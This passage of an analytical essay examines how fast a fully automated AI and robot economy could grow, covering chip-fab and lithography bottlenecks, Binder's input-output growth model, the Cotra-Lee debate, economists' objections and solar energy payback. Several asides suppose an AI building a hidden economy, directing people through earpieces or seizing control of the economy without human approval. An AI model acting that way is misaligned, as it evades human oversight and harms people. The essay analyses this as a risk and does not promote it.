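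The chip factory (or "fab") then builds the circuits on the wafer in layers. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, washes away part of the film and etches the exposed material beneath. Other machines implant atoms of boron or phosphorus to control where current can flow, add films a few atoms thick, and polish the surface flat. A modern chip can have a hundred layers and needs thousands of steps, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching sand to think*. Turning a bare wafer into a finished chip takes about three months, according to both that source and You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*.

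The machine that projects the pattern is the hardest to replace. Advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells a machine that can use it. A laser hits about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors, which Zeiss in Germany polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. Each machine weighs well over 100 tonnes, costs around $200 million or more, and contains parts from a great many other firms.

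ASML's customers also need extremely pure chemicals, as well as etching, coating and inspection machines supplied mainly by American and Japanese companies. Some chips require gallium, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's raw supply (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026).

A leading-edge fab now costs around $20 billion, twice the figure Ellery gave in 2016. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first modern factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. This took about three and a half years even with TSMC's long experience, though it builds faster in Taiwan. In that time, the rest of an economy that doubles every year would grow about elevenfold.

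### Why a chip factory cannot be small

A workshop can make one gearbox a week with a few machine tools, but an advanced chip factory needs at least one of every kind of chip-making machine, however few chips it makes. It also needs clean air, pure water and a supply of chemicals for all of them.

By a rough estimate, the smallest plant would make about 1.6 million large AI processors a year. Suppose it has one EUV machine, which exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time. If each wafer passes through the machine 20 times, the plant can finish about 52,000 wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about 60 processors, and the estimate assumes that half of them work.

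A secret economy with 1,000 robots working around the clock would do the jobs of about 4,000 people. In Binder's central case, a server with eight processors provides enough computing to replace 130 workers, so the economy would need about 250 processors. The smallest plant would make more than 6,000 times as many every year. After ten doublings, the economy would have a million robots and need about 256,000 processors, less than a fifth of one year's output. Binder's figure for computing per worker could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If each worker needed a hundred times as much, one year's output would be enough for 64,000 robots, which is still a large economy to hide.

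A small economy is therefore much better off buying chips. At the prices Binder uses, servers with 250 processors cost about $9 million, which a medium-sized company could afford. Enough of these servers for a million robots would cost nearly $9 billion. To avoid buying chips, a hidden builder would have to build a chip factory worth tens of billions of dollars, and the plants that supply it, long before the rest of the economy could use the factory's output.

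In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage. Nvidia's recent AI processors have more than 100 billion. A small workshop might make simple motor controllers, but not the processors that a capable AI runs on.

### Would chips slow an industrial boom?

An open economy the size of America's or China's can easily use everything a chip factory makes. But it has to build many such factories quickly, and people disagree about whether it could.

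When Binder published his estimate that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, one commenter replied that doubling the production of advanced chips looked like the main obstacle. The commenter still thought a fast boom was likely but wanted to see this problem analysed. Binder answered that chips would make up a small share of the economy's physical capital even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that if factories take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. He also allowed that a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in his statistics. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that the outcome depends on whether more spending can speed up "a very complex sector with long lead times", and that chips might delay the fourth doubling even if they did not delay the first.

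Binder is right about the cost of chips. In his central case, the data centre capacity that directs a given amount of physical labour costs about half as much as the robot bodies that perform it, and chips account for only about half of that data centre cost. An economy could therefore pay several times the present price for chips and still grow quickly.

But a shortage of an input can stop production even when that input is a small share of the cost. Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the car's price by 0.1 per cent. Yet carmakers closed plants in 2025 because for some weeks they could not get rare-earth magnets at all. A low cost share means the economy can afford to expand the industry, but it does not make the expansion quicker.

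The speed depends heavily on the lithography machines. Suppose, in round numbers, that ASML delivers 50 EUV machines a year to factories that already have 300, so the stock grows by a sixth in a year. To double it in a year, ASML would have to deliver 300. According to the investor newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, the company plans to raise its production capacity by about 30 per cent in 2027. In this example, that would mean 65 machines instead of 50, which is a big increase for ASML and its suppliers but still far short of 300.

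Forecasts for chip capacity are similarly modest. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* cites a projection by SEMI, the industry's trade body, that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow 14 per cent a year, doubling in a little over five years. If all other machinery doubled every year for four years while chip capacity grew at the projected rate, there would be 16 times as much machinery and 1.7 times the chip capacity, or about a tenth as much capacity per machine as at the start.

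This projection assumes human engineers and ordinary demand. The same article accepts that AI could help a factory find defects and adjust its settings. AI could also divert chips that now go into phones and laptops, and write software that needs fewer chips. These measures might cover the first few doublings, which fits the commenter's guess that the shortage would come later.

A further reply in the exchange with Binder suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand rapidly, but that production of older chips, which have larger features, would be much easier to expand. Nikon and Canon, as well as ASML, sell machines for making these chips, which are good enough for motors and sensors. They could also run AI models, though less efficiently. On Binder's figures, a robot's body draws about 1 kilowatt and its share of the data centre a further 0.4. If older chips used ten times the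 power for the same calculations, the total would rise from 1.4 to about 4.7 kilowatts per robot. The economy could still grow, but more slowly, because it would need more power and many more chips.

Chips therefore look more likely to delay a boom by some years than to prevent one. They are a much bigger problem for the fastest forecasts. If a chip takes three months to make and the economy doubles every month, the economy will be eight times as large by the time chips started today are finished. Forethought's doubling times of days or weeks would need a completely different way of making computers.

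### Know-how that nobody has written down

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could run all this without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee emphasizes tacit knowledge, the skills workers learn through practice and never write down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working.

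Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these jobs while the experts are still there, because chips are in short supply and automating their production would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI may also become able to learn a new task from textbooks and trial and error, though it would do the task badly at first.

The magnet industry supports Lee's view of how much tacit knowledge matters. Making magnets is simpler than making chips, and the companies trying to copy the processes have money, engineers and the published science. Yet the IEA lists practical knowledge of how to make magnets to industrial standards among the things they still lack. But Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts at once, while Cotra expects AI to learn beside them. TSMC has already moved know-how to a new country by sending experienced technicians from Taiwan when it could not find enough skilled workers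 in Arizona. The plant went into production about a year later than first planned.

Learning by trial and error, without teachers, would be slow. If each full test of a process takes three months, ten tests in a row take two and a half years, however clever the experimenter. Factories shorten this by testing a few steps at a time and running many wafers in parallel. A very capable AI would also choose its tests better than people do. So Lee's decades seem too long for such an AI, though it would probably still need years.

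Cotra's first answer works better for chip factories than for the rest of the chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked who would bother to train AI for the thousands of obscure jobs upstream, where there is less money to make. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover them, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history together. Her forecast therefore depends on robots that can handle unfamiliar physical work, and today's humanoid robots cannot.

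### How many people would still be needed

Lee says it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. Present growth does not rule out a faster increase. Humanoid makers will ship about 50,000 robots in 2026 if the second half of the year matches the first. If output then doubled every year, cumulative production would reach 100 million by the end of 2036 and exceed a billion by 2040. Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, and if that growth continued, the total would pass 100 million in 2032. Magnet supply would limit production well before the total reached 100 million, because even doubling every year would require about 51 million robots in 2036 alone, more than three times as many as the announced magnet plants outside China could supply with magnets.

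These totals also count robots that have worn out, and Lee doubts that robots will soon last long enough to be worth buying. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but have not. They are stronger evidence than his other example, Waymo's self-driving cars, which were held back largely by software that better AI would fix. Starship's robots already worked, and Lee suspects that upkeep and thin profits slowed their spread.

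Cotra and Lee also disagree about the last human jobs. Cotra pictures millions of robots with only thousands of people doing odd tasks. Lee thinks machines will take over 95 to 99 per cent of a job, but people will do the rest for a long time. If an AI economy had work for 10 million people and robots did 99 per cent of it, the rest would still take 100,000 people. Robots would have to do 99.99 per cent to reduce that number to 1,000.

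Location makes this harder, as Lee's example of the mine in Chile suggests. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about four people on ordinary shifts. A supply chain with 10,000 sites that each need someone on hand would employ about 42,000 people, even if each had almost nothing to do. A thousand people could cover fewer than 240 sites. Cotra's thousands of people become plausible only if the AI economy is much more compact than ours, with fewer products and fewer mines, or if the sites can wait for a travelling repair crew. Dropping most consumer goods would help a good deal, but chips alone need suppliers on several continents.

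Lee expects that an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least ten years before robots could replace them, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks this would still take tens of millions of people. A takeover that relied on them would have to keep them working, but it would not have to wait for better robot hands.

Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years, or if automation stopped spreading through the industries that support AI. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments begin such a rise, though for now more of the robots greet visitors than work in mines or chip factories.

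## How fast a fully automated economy could double

If robots and AI can do every job from the quartz mine to the robot factory, how fast the machine economy grows depends on how long it takes to build a second set of mines, power stations and factories. A researcher can get most of the data needed to work this out from input-output tables and official records of how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

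### From a table to a growth rate

An invented economy with only two industries, steel and machines, illustrates the method. Its ore and power are free. To make $100 million of machines a year, the machine shops use up $40 million of steel and need $100 million of lathes, presses and robots. The steelworks need $1.50 of machines for every dollar of steel they make in a year, so they hold another $60 million of machines.

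The two industries together own $160 million of machines and make $100 million of new ones a year. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, $16 million of the output replaces them and the other $84 million adds to the stock. The growth rate is 84 / 160 = 0.525 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.525 = 1.32 years, or about 16 months.

This economy grows at its maximum rate because nobody consumes anything and the two industries are the right sizes for each other. If only $30 million of the machines were in steelworks, they would make $20 million of steel, enough for $50 million of new machines. After replacements, the stock would grow at about 0.21 a year until the steelworks caught up. If the industries were the right sizes but people took half of the $84 million surplus as cars and washing machines, the rate would be 0.26. Running every machine twice as long would raise the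 rate to 1.15, because $80 million of machines could then produce the same $100 million. This assumes that machines wear out with age and not with use.

With hundreds of industries the bookkeeping is the same, but it takes matrix algebra:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs to own. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which the equation balances with every industry's output above zero. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow at this rate.

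Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950, and Binder notes that he came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy still looked much the same in 1950. A machine economy would look very different from today's, so the calculation applies the tables to a much larger change than Leontief did.

### A doubling time of about a year

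Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Most plants stand idle for much of the week, so running them day and night, with normal stops for maintenance, would raise the rate to 0.85. Running them without any stops would give 1.38, which Binder treats as a theoretical ceiling.

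Robots and computers also cost money, so Binder adds them as two extra industries. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers, and computing costs what the previous section described. With plants running day and night, the growth rate falls only from 0.85 to 0.788, which gives a doubling time of about 10.6 months. In the pessimistic case, replacing labour takes ten times as much robot and computer capital, and plants keep their present hours. The economy then doubles in 2.1 years. The tenfold increase implies a $300,000 robot, which Binder says is not far from what full-size humanoids cost today, so this case deserves more attention than the word "pessimistic" suggests.

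The cost of robots matters so little because robots and data centres together make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix. Construction makes up nearly 20 per cent, up from 4.7 per cent today, and machinery makes up 17 per cent, up from 1.1 per cent.

The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, giving doubling times of one year to just under two.

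Today's economies grow far more slowly because a country that built twice as many factories would not have enough workers to run them. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing what wears out.

### Ore, fuel, delay and consumption

Fast growth would force miners to use poorer ore, and copper is the main concern among the common metals. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and about 0.5 per cent now. Each time the grade halves, miners must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper in an economy twice the present size, and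 3.3 times as much in one ten times the present size. In the larger economy, the ore would contain only about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals instead of in separate grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines are a very small part of industry, so doubling the equipment they need lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.786. Multiplying it by twenty lowers the rate to 0.751. Binder puts the realistic loss from all metal ores at about 0.02 a year. Manufacturers could also replace copper wire with aluminium, whose ore is plentiful. Aluminium wire is thicker than copper wire for the same current, but lighter. The estimate looks sound for about three doublings, after which it relies on substitutes that the model does not include.

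Fuel is a bigger problem because industry burns it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, roughly half of the recoverable total. Binder estimates that about 500 billion of that went into building the present stock of capital. Building a second stock of the same size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what the economy burns during construction. About 1,500 billion barrels are left, so an economy five times the present size would need more oil than is left. If oil and gas wells needed five times as much equipment per barrel, the growth rate would fall to 0.58, and at twenty times it would fall to 0.23.

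Natural gas and coal would last much longer, but burning them would do heavy damage to the climate. Binder also models an economy that runs on electricity alone. At costs projected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.50 per year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, so the economy would double in about a year and a half. The solar figure is too optimistic because, as Binder has since conceded, four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night.

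Construction delays slow growth because machinery in a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, a year's delay hardly matters. At 0.8 a year, the rest of the economy more than doubles while the builders finish. Take a single industry that makes k dollars of equipment a year for each dollar of equipment it owns, and suppose that new equipment starts work τ years after the industry makes it. Its growth rate g then satisfies

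g = k e^(−gτ)

With k at 0.8 and a delay of one year, the annual growth rate g is 0.49. Making the machinery ten times as productive raises g only to about 1.6, which cuts the doubling time from 17 months to five. As an economy grows faster, its growth rate depends more on delays and less on how productive its machines are.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. A building's components wait, on average, only about half the construction time before use, because some are installed just before the building opens. In Binder's full model, an average wait of six months for buildings lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.68, one year lowers it to 0.60, and two years to 0.49.

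Consumption slows growth the most. Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Under his illustrative settings, consumption cuts growth roughly in half. The table adds the factors that slow growth one at a time, for plants running day and night.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
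| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers at central cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice the equipment for mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The third row seems too mild to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, as it is meant to. Binder's figure for solar power with storage is 0.45, not 0.70. If delays reduced this by a similar share, the rate would be a little under 0.4 and the doubling time about 22 months, even if nothing were consumed. This fits his remark elsewhere that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. A doubling time of about a year therefore needs either a lot of coal and gas or cheaper clean power than the 2030 projections assume.

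How much people would consume is partly a political matter. Binder expects rivalry to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries can each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years. Demand would not run out quickly, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An AI that had taken control of the economy and cared little for human consumption could come closer to the maximum growth rate than any government that had to please voters.

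### Starting from today's industries

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has far too much retail and housing, and too little machinery. In the second part of the series, Binder models the shift to that mix with a simpler 71-industry table. In the model, an imaginary planner invests for the fastest long-run growth but may not let anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

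Machinery and metals double within months, because these industries are now small and the planner can redirect a lot of effort into them. Electricity and the other utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter, since they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy. Utility output doubles after 2.4 years if plants run day and night, and after 4.3 years at present hours. If half of output is saved and construction takes an extra half-year, doubling takes 4.3 years even with plants running day and night, and the next doubling takes only 2.3 years. In a more pessimistic case, with less than a third of output saved and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

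Converting or scrapping existing buildings and equipment saves the planner at most a few months, because people are still using most of them and a house is of little use as a factory.

Binder also gives a simpler calculation, in which investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a separate automated sector. At 13 per cent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in around five years. At 0.1 per cent it still doubles in about twelve. The automated sector grows mostly by itself, so a small programme reaches the same size as a large one some years later. The calculation assumes that the small programme can buy whatever it needs from the ordinary economy and build efficient plants at any scale, which the previous section showed is untrue of chips.

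All these timelines start on the day machines can do every job. The model has about 20 million robots by the fourth year. Binder compares this with a study by the research group Epoch AI, which considered annual production of 5 to 15 million humanoid robots plausible by 2030 if demand surged. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the number manufacturers will probably ship in 2026.

### Older recipes and cheaper machines

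Binder argues that American factories of 2017 are poorly suited to a robot economy because engineers designed them around human workers and their wages. In the third part of his series, he changes the production methods, but only to ones that have been used before or need no new technology. His central estimate for the maximum growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

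He is most confident about removing what exists only for people, such as offices, canteens and payroll departments. With this change and somewhat shorter construction delays, the rate is 0.88. He then raises the average plant's productivity part of the way towards that of the best plants. In a typical industry, a plant that outperforms 90 per cent of the others makes about half as much again from the same inputs, and he estimates that AI could close about a third of the gap through better management and equipment.

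He also assumes less durable machines. At today's interest rates, it is worth building a machine to last 30 years. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time that machine wears out, so the machine's output will be negligible relative to the economy for most of its life. A cheaper machine that lasts a few years would be a better investment. His last change is to use more labour and less equipment, because robots and computers would cost about 8 per cent of a present wage. Together, the four changes give about 1.3 to 1.4.

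Historical statistics support the idea that equipment-heavy methods slow growth. Using American tables, Binder finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less capital per tonne. When his model can use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and he adds most of the other changes, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8.

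These figures are less reliable than those in the first part. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades, and for many of them he has to compare inflation-adjusted dollar values instead of tonnes. He also did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new mix of methods. His upper range seems reachable in principle, but it needs several uncertain changes to work together. Combining a 1947 steel mill with 2017 electronics, for example, is less plausible than eliminating offices.

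### From a year to a week

Forethought's note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, covers a longer period and divides it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who become more productive because they have expert advice and better plans. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third stage uses nanotechnology, machines that work at the scale of molecules.

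Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. This is their hardest claim to accept, because tenfold growth in five years means doubling every 18 months with a workforce that barely grows. Binder's planner can add robots as fast as factories build them, yet still takes 2.4 to 4.3 years to double energy output for the first time. Better management might make existing plants more productive, but they would soon need more power stations, which are slow to build even with good advice.

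For the second stage, they estimate a doubling time of about a year, assuming full automation and today's physical technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double. This partly reflects weak demand, because companies buy robots only for the few jobs robots can do. The six-year figure therefore doesn't show how fast factories could make them. Binder's calculation supports the one-year estimate better because it covers the whole supply chain. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

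The figure of days or weeks for the third stage has much weaker support. Davidson and Hadshar base it on how quickly small organisms reproduce and on experience curves, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If every doubling of the robot stock cut the time for the next by a fifth, starting from one year, the stock would need about 18 doublings to reach a doubling time of one week. Those doublings would take just under five years and multiply the stock by about 260,000.

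If the economy began with a million robots using a kilowatt each, it would end with 260 billion, using more than ten times as much energy as humanity does now. The doubling time can therefore fall to a week only if the machines become much smaller or more efficient. Delays would also have to shrink. Under the delay formula given earlier, an economy that doubles weekly and needs a week to put new machines to work must produce machines equal to its own value every five days. Bacteria do something like this, but no industrial process comes close. The note is explicitly rough, and its one-year estimate deserves considerably more confidence than its one-week estimate.

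### Averages that hide shortages

Binder's model assumes that doubling the plant in any industry doubles its output. This is reasonable for cement and motors but not for chip factories, which have a large minimum size. Averaging can also hide bottlenecks, because his equipment data cover only about 70 broad groups, and each of the 398 industries is given its group's average. Chip factories therefore get the same ratio of equipment to output as electronics makers in general, although they need far more equipment for the same output.

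The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. A rare-earth magnet that an American factory buys from China appears in the tables as a purchase from an industry, and the model in effect assumes that American plants could make more such magnets by the usual methods. The magnet shortage of 2025 showed that they could not do so quickly.

The order backlogs of several years for turbines and transformers are a further difficulty. In the third part, Binder leaves them out because they measure the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build the equipment. This is right for an economy already growing steadily, but in the first few years everyone would be ordering the same turbines at once, and a planner who foresaw every shortage would do better than real investors.

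Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The first two parts assume no new inventions, although an economy with millions of AI engineers would surely produce some. On balance, the one-year figure is credible as an average for heavy industry, though a shortage of a single component would not show up in it.

The calculation also does not show whether anyone will build such an economy. A reader who shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, and that this forecast may be correct.

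### Why many economists expect slower growth

Most economists expect far less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53 per cent because some tasks are hard for AI to learn. Binder objects that such forecasts essentially assume AI will keep its 2023 abilities. Acemoglu's figure may be a fair estimate of what those systems could add, but it does not apply to an economy in which machines do all the work.

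Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect slow growth at first, even though they accept that AI will keep improving quickly. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) compares machines and people at single tasks in American industry, and finds that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of their Princeton talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes about half of past growth to automation.

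But the tasks that people still do hold back the rest, and Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. If every task is essential, and machines take over a share f of the work at no cost, output can rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − f)

once the freed workers have moved to the remaining tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. Automating half of all work would double output once, and automating 95 per cent would raise it twentyfold. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers invert matrices at lightning speed, he notes, but people still decide which matrices to invert.

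In Jones and Tonetti's paper, AI raises output by 4 per cent by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). At that rate, output would double every 5.7 years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent, a doubling in about 2.6 years, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones will consider. Conversable Economist agrees with Jones in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

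Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it needs more workers, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. His argument assumes that the freed workers can do the jobs that still need people. It is weakest where those jobs need somebody on site, like the work at Lee's Chilean mine, or rare skills, since an accountant can't quickly learn to repair lithography machines.

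So the two sides mostly disagree about how soon machines will take over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace of automation from history, when engineers had to invent a separate machine for almost every task. History will be a poor guide if one general-purpose AI can learn most tasks, but there is not yet evidence from humanoid robots that it can learn the physical ones.

Some of the disagreement also arises because economists forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, rather than physical output. If factories made a hundred times as many machines and the price fell by 99 per cent, total spending on machines would stay the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of GDP, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease, while physical output can still grow very fast. Physical output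 is the relevant measure for machines that build more machines, because they do not need services such as haircuts or childcare, whatever share of GDP those services take up.

Physical work could itself contain a permanent bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* models two versions of this argument. With limited computing power, people may keep doing some physical tasks because automating them costs too much. With unlimited computing power, people stay necessary only if at least one essential task would be infinitely expensive to automate. The model assumes that such bottlenecks exist without demonstrating it. Human brains and bodies do all these tasks on a modest supply of food, so an infinite cost is hard to believe. A high cost that lasts for some decades is much more plausible.

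*Some Simple Economics of AGI* identifies human verification as the last bottleneck. Even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, people will have to check the results, and their time is limited. This would certainly slow careful companies, but it gives little protection in the catastrophe scenarios, where an AI would not wait for human approval and a government in an arms race might skip it.

Theory does not settle whether growth would become explosive. In earlier models, explosive growth usually required machines to be good substitutes for workers from the start. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth becomes explosive even if production at any given moment requires both machines and workers. More output generates more data, the data let machines take over more tasks, and the new machines produce more output. Data or machines alone would give only finite growth. The model shows that bottlenecks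 need not limit growth forever, but models of this kind cannot predict when that limit will end.

Slow adoption and regulation are the remaining reasons for doubt. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty over when human-level AI will arrive. This is fair for his purpose, though a few years could matter a lot to anyone trying to prepare. He also argues that regulation cannot stop the boom for long, because an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" and countries that refused would fall behind. The supply chains in the previous section make this less certain. Only a few countries make the magnets, lithography machines and precision screws that such an economy would need, so their governments could delay everyone else for years by refusing to sell. But they would have to agree with one another, and each year of refusal would give other countries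 more reason to make their own.

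## The energy needed to build the machines that supply energy

In Binder's model, switching from fossil fuels to solar power cuts the growth rate of a fully automated economy from 0.79 a year to 0.45. Panels take a lot of energy to make, and an economy that runs on solar power can only get that energy from panels it already has. In the fourth part of his series, Binder works out how quickly a better solar power system could generate the energy used to build it, and whether the power supply would then allow the economy to double in weeks.

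### From payback time to growth rate

Take an economy whose only energy source is solar panels, which together supply a power P. Adding one watt of supply takes E joules, so the payback time T is the time one watt needs to deliver E joules. If the economy spends all its power on making panels, then

dP/dt = P / T

and the supply grows exponentially at r = 1/T. A real economy cannot reach this rate, because it also has to run its mines, robots and computers. So 1 divided by the payback time is an upper limit on growth. With a payback time of one year, the economy needs at least 8.3 months to double. With ten days, it needs at least a week.

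This assumes that panels last much longer than T. If each one fails after a time L, the limit becomes the solution of

rT = 1 − e^(−rL)

With T at one year and L at 25 years, r is still almost exactly 1. If L is two years, r falls to 0.80. If L is one year, the panels return only the energy used to build them, so the economy cannot grow.

Most published energy payback times for solar panels are close to a year. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the current figure at about one year, depending on location. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for monocrystalline silicon on a European roof and 0.9 for cadmium telluride, a thin-film material. Worldwide, payback ranges from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 in Canada, according to *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021). Manufacturers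 have shortened payback partly by cutting silicon use from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024 (Fraunhofer ISE, *Photovoltaics Report*, 2025).

These figures are a little too favourable for an economy that runs only on solar power. Analysts usually count each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to generate it. They convert the electricity used to make the panel in the same way, so the conversion cancels out for that input. But the convention makes the fuel and heat used to make the panel look smaller relative to its output than they would if panels had to supply them.

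Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, counts only the electricity that comes out. He estimates that building a large solar farm in Central Europe takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity, and that each kilowatt then yields 1.1 to 1.2 megawatt-hours a year, for a payback time of 1.7 to 2 years. This method errs in the other direction, because it counts the electricity used in manufacturing as fuel.

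### Solar power with today's technology

Any industry has a similar payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself and the equipment its suppliers use. Binder calculates these times from the same input-output tables, again assuming that plants run day and night without people or the facilities people need.

| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time in an all-electric solar economy |
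|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

In the solar economy, the power sector takes about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole can grow at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months. Binder derives the 1.6 years from financial statistics, while Beck gets 1.7 to 2 years by counting materials and components, so their agreement is good evidence that both estimates are roughly right.

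With today's energy sources, the maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year. Free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, because the economy would still need machine tools to make machine tools and steel to make steelworks. Cheap energy matters a great deal to an economy that has given up fossil fuels, but it cannot by itself produce monthly or weekly doublings.

Storage makes the solar case worse. Beck starts from a Central European supply that is four-fifths wind and one-fifth solar and that returns 10.7 to 16 times the energy put into it over its life. Adding one hour of battery storage reduces this to between 7.1 and 12.5, and adding 24 hours reduces it to between 0.7 and 2.3. With a 30-year life, a system with a return of 2.3 takes 13 years to return the energy put into it, and one with a return below 1 never does.

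Beck calls these cases illustrative, and they are demanding because Central Europe has long spells of dark, windless winter weather. A factory in a desert would mostly need to store enough energy for the night. His totals also include replacement batteries, which a fast-growing economy would build years later, when it had far more power. Even so, an economy that ran day and night on today's panels and batteries would probably grow more slowly than 0.48 a year.

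One commenter also cited payback time in objecting to Forethought's forecast of doublings in days or weeks, arguing that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than its panels could generate the energy used to make them. Another replied that nothing in physics fixes the payback time at a year, and pointed to duckweed, a floating plant that lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two. The objection holds for present panels, but physics does allow shorter payback times.

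### The least energy that materials need

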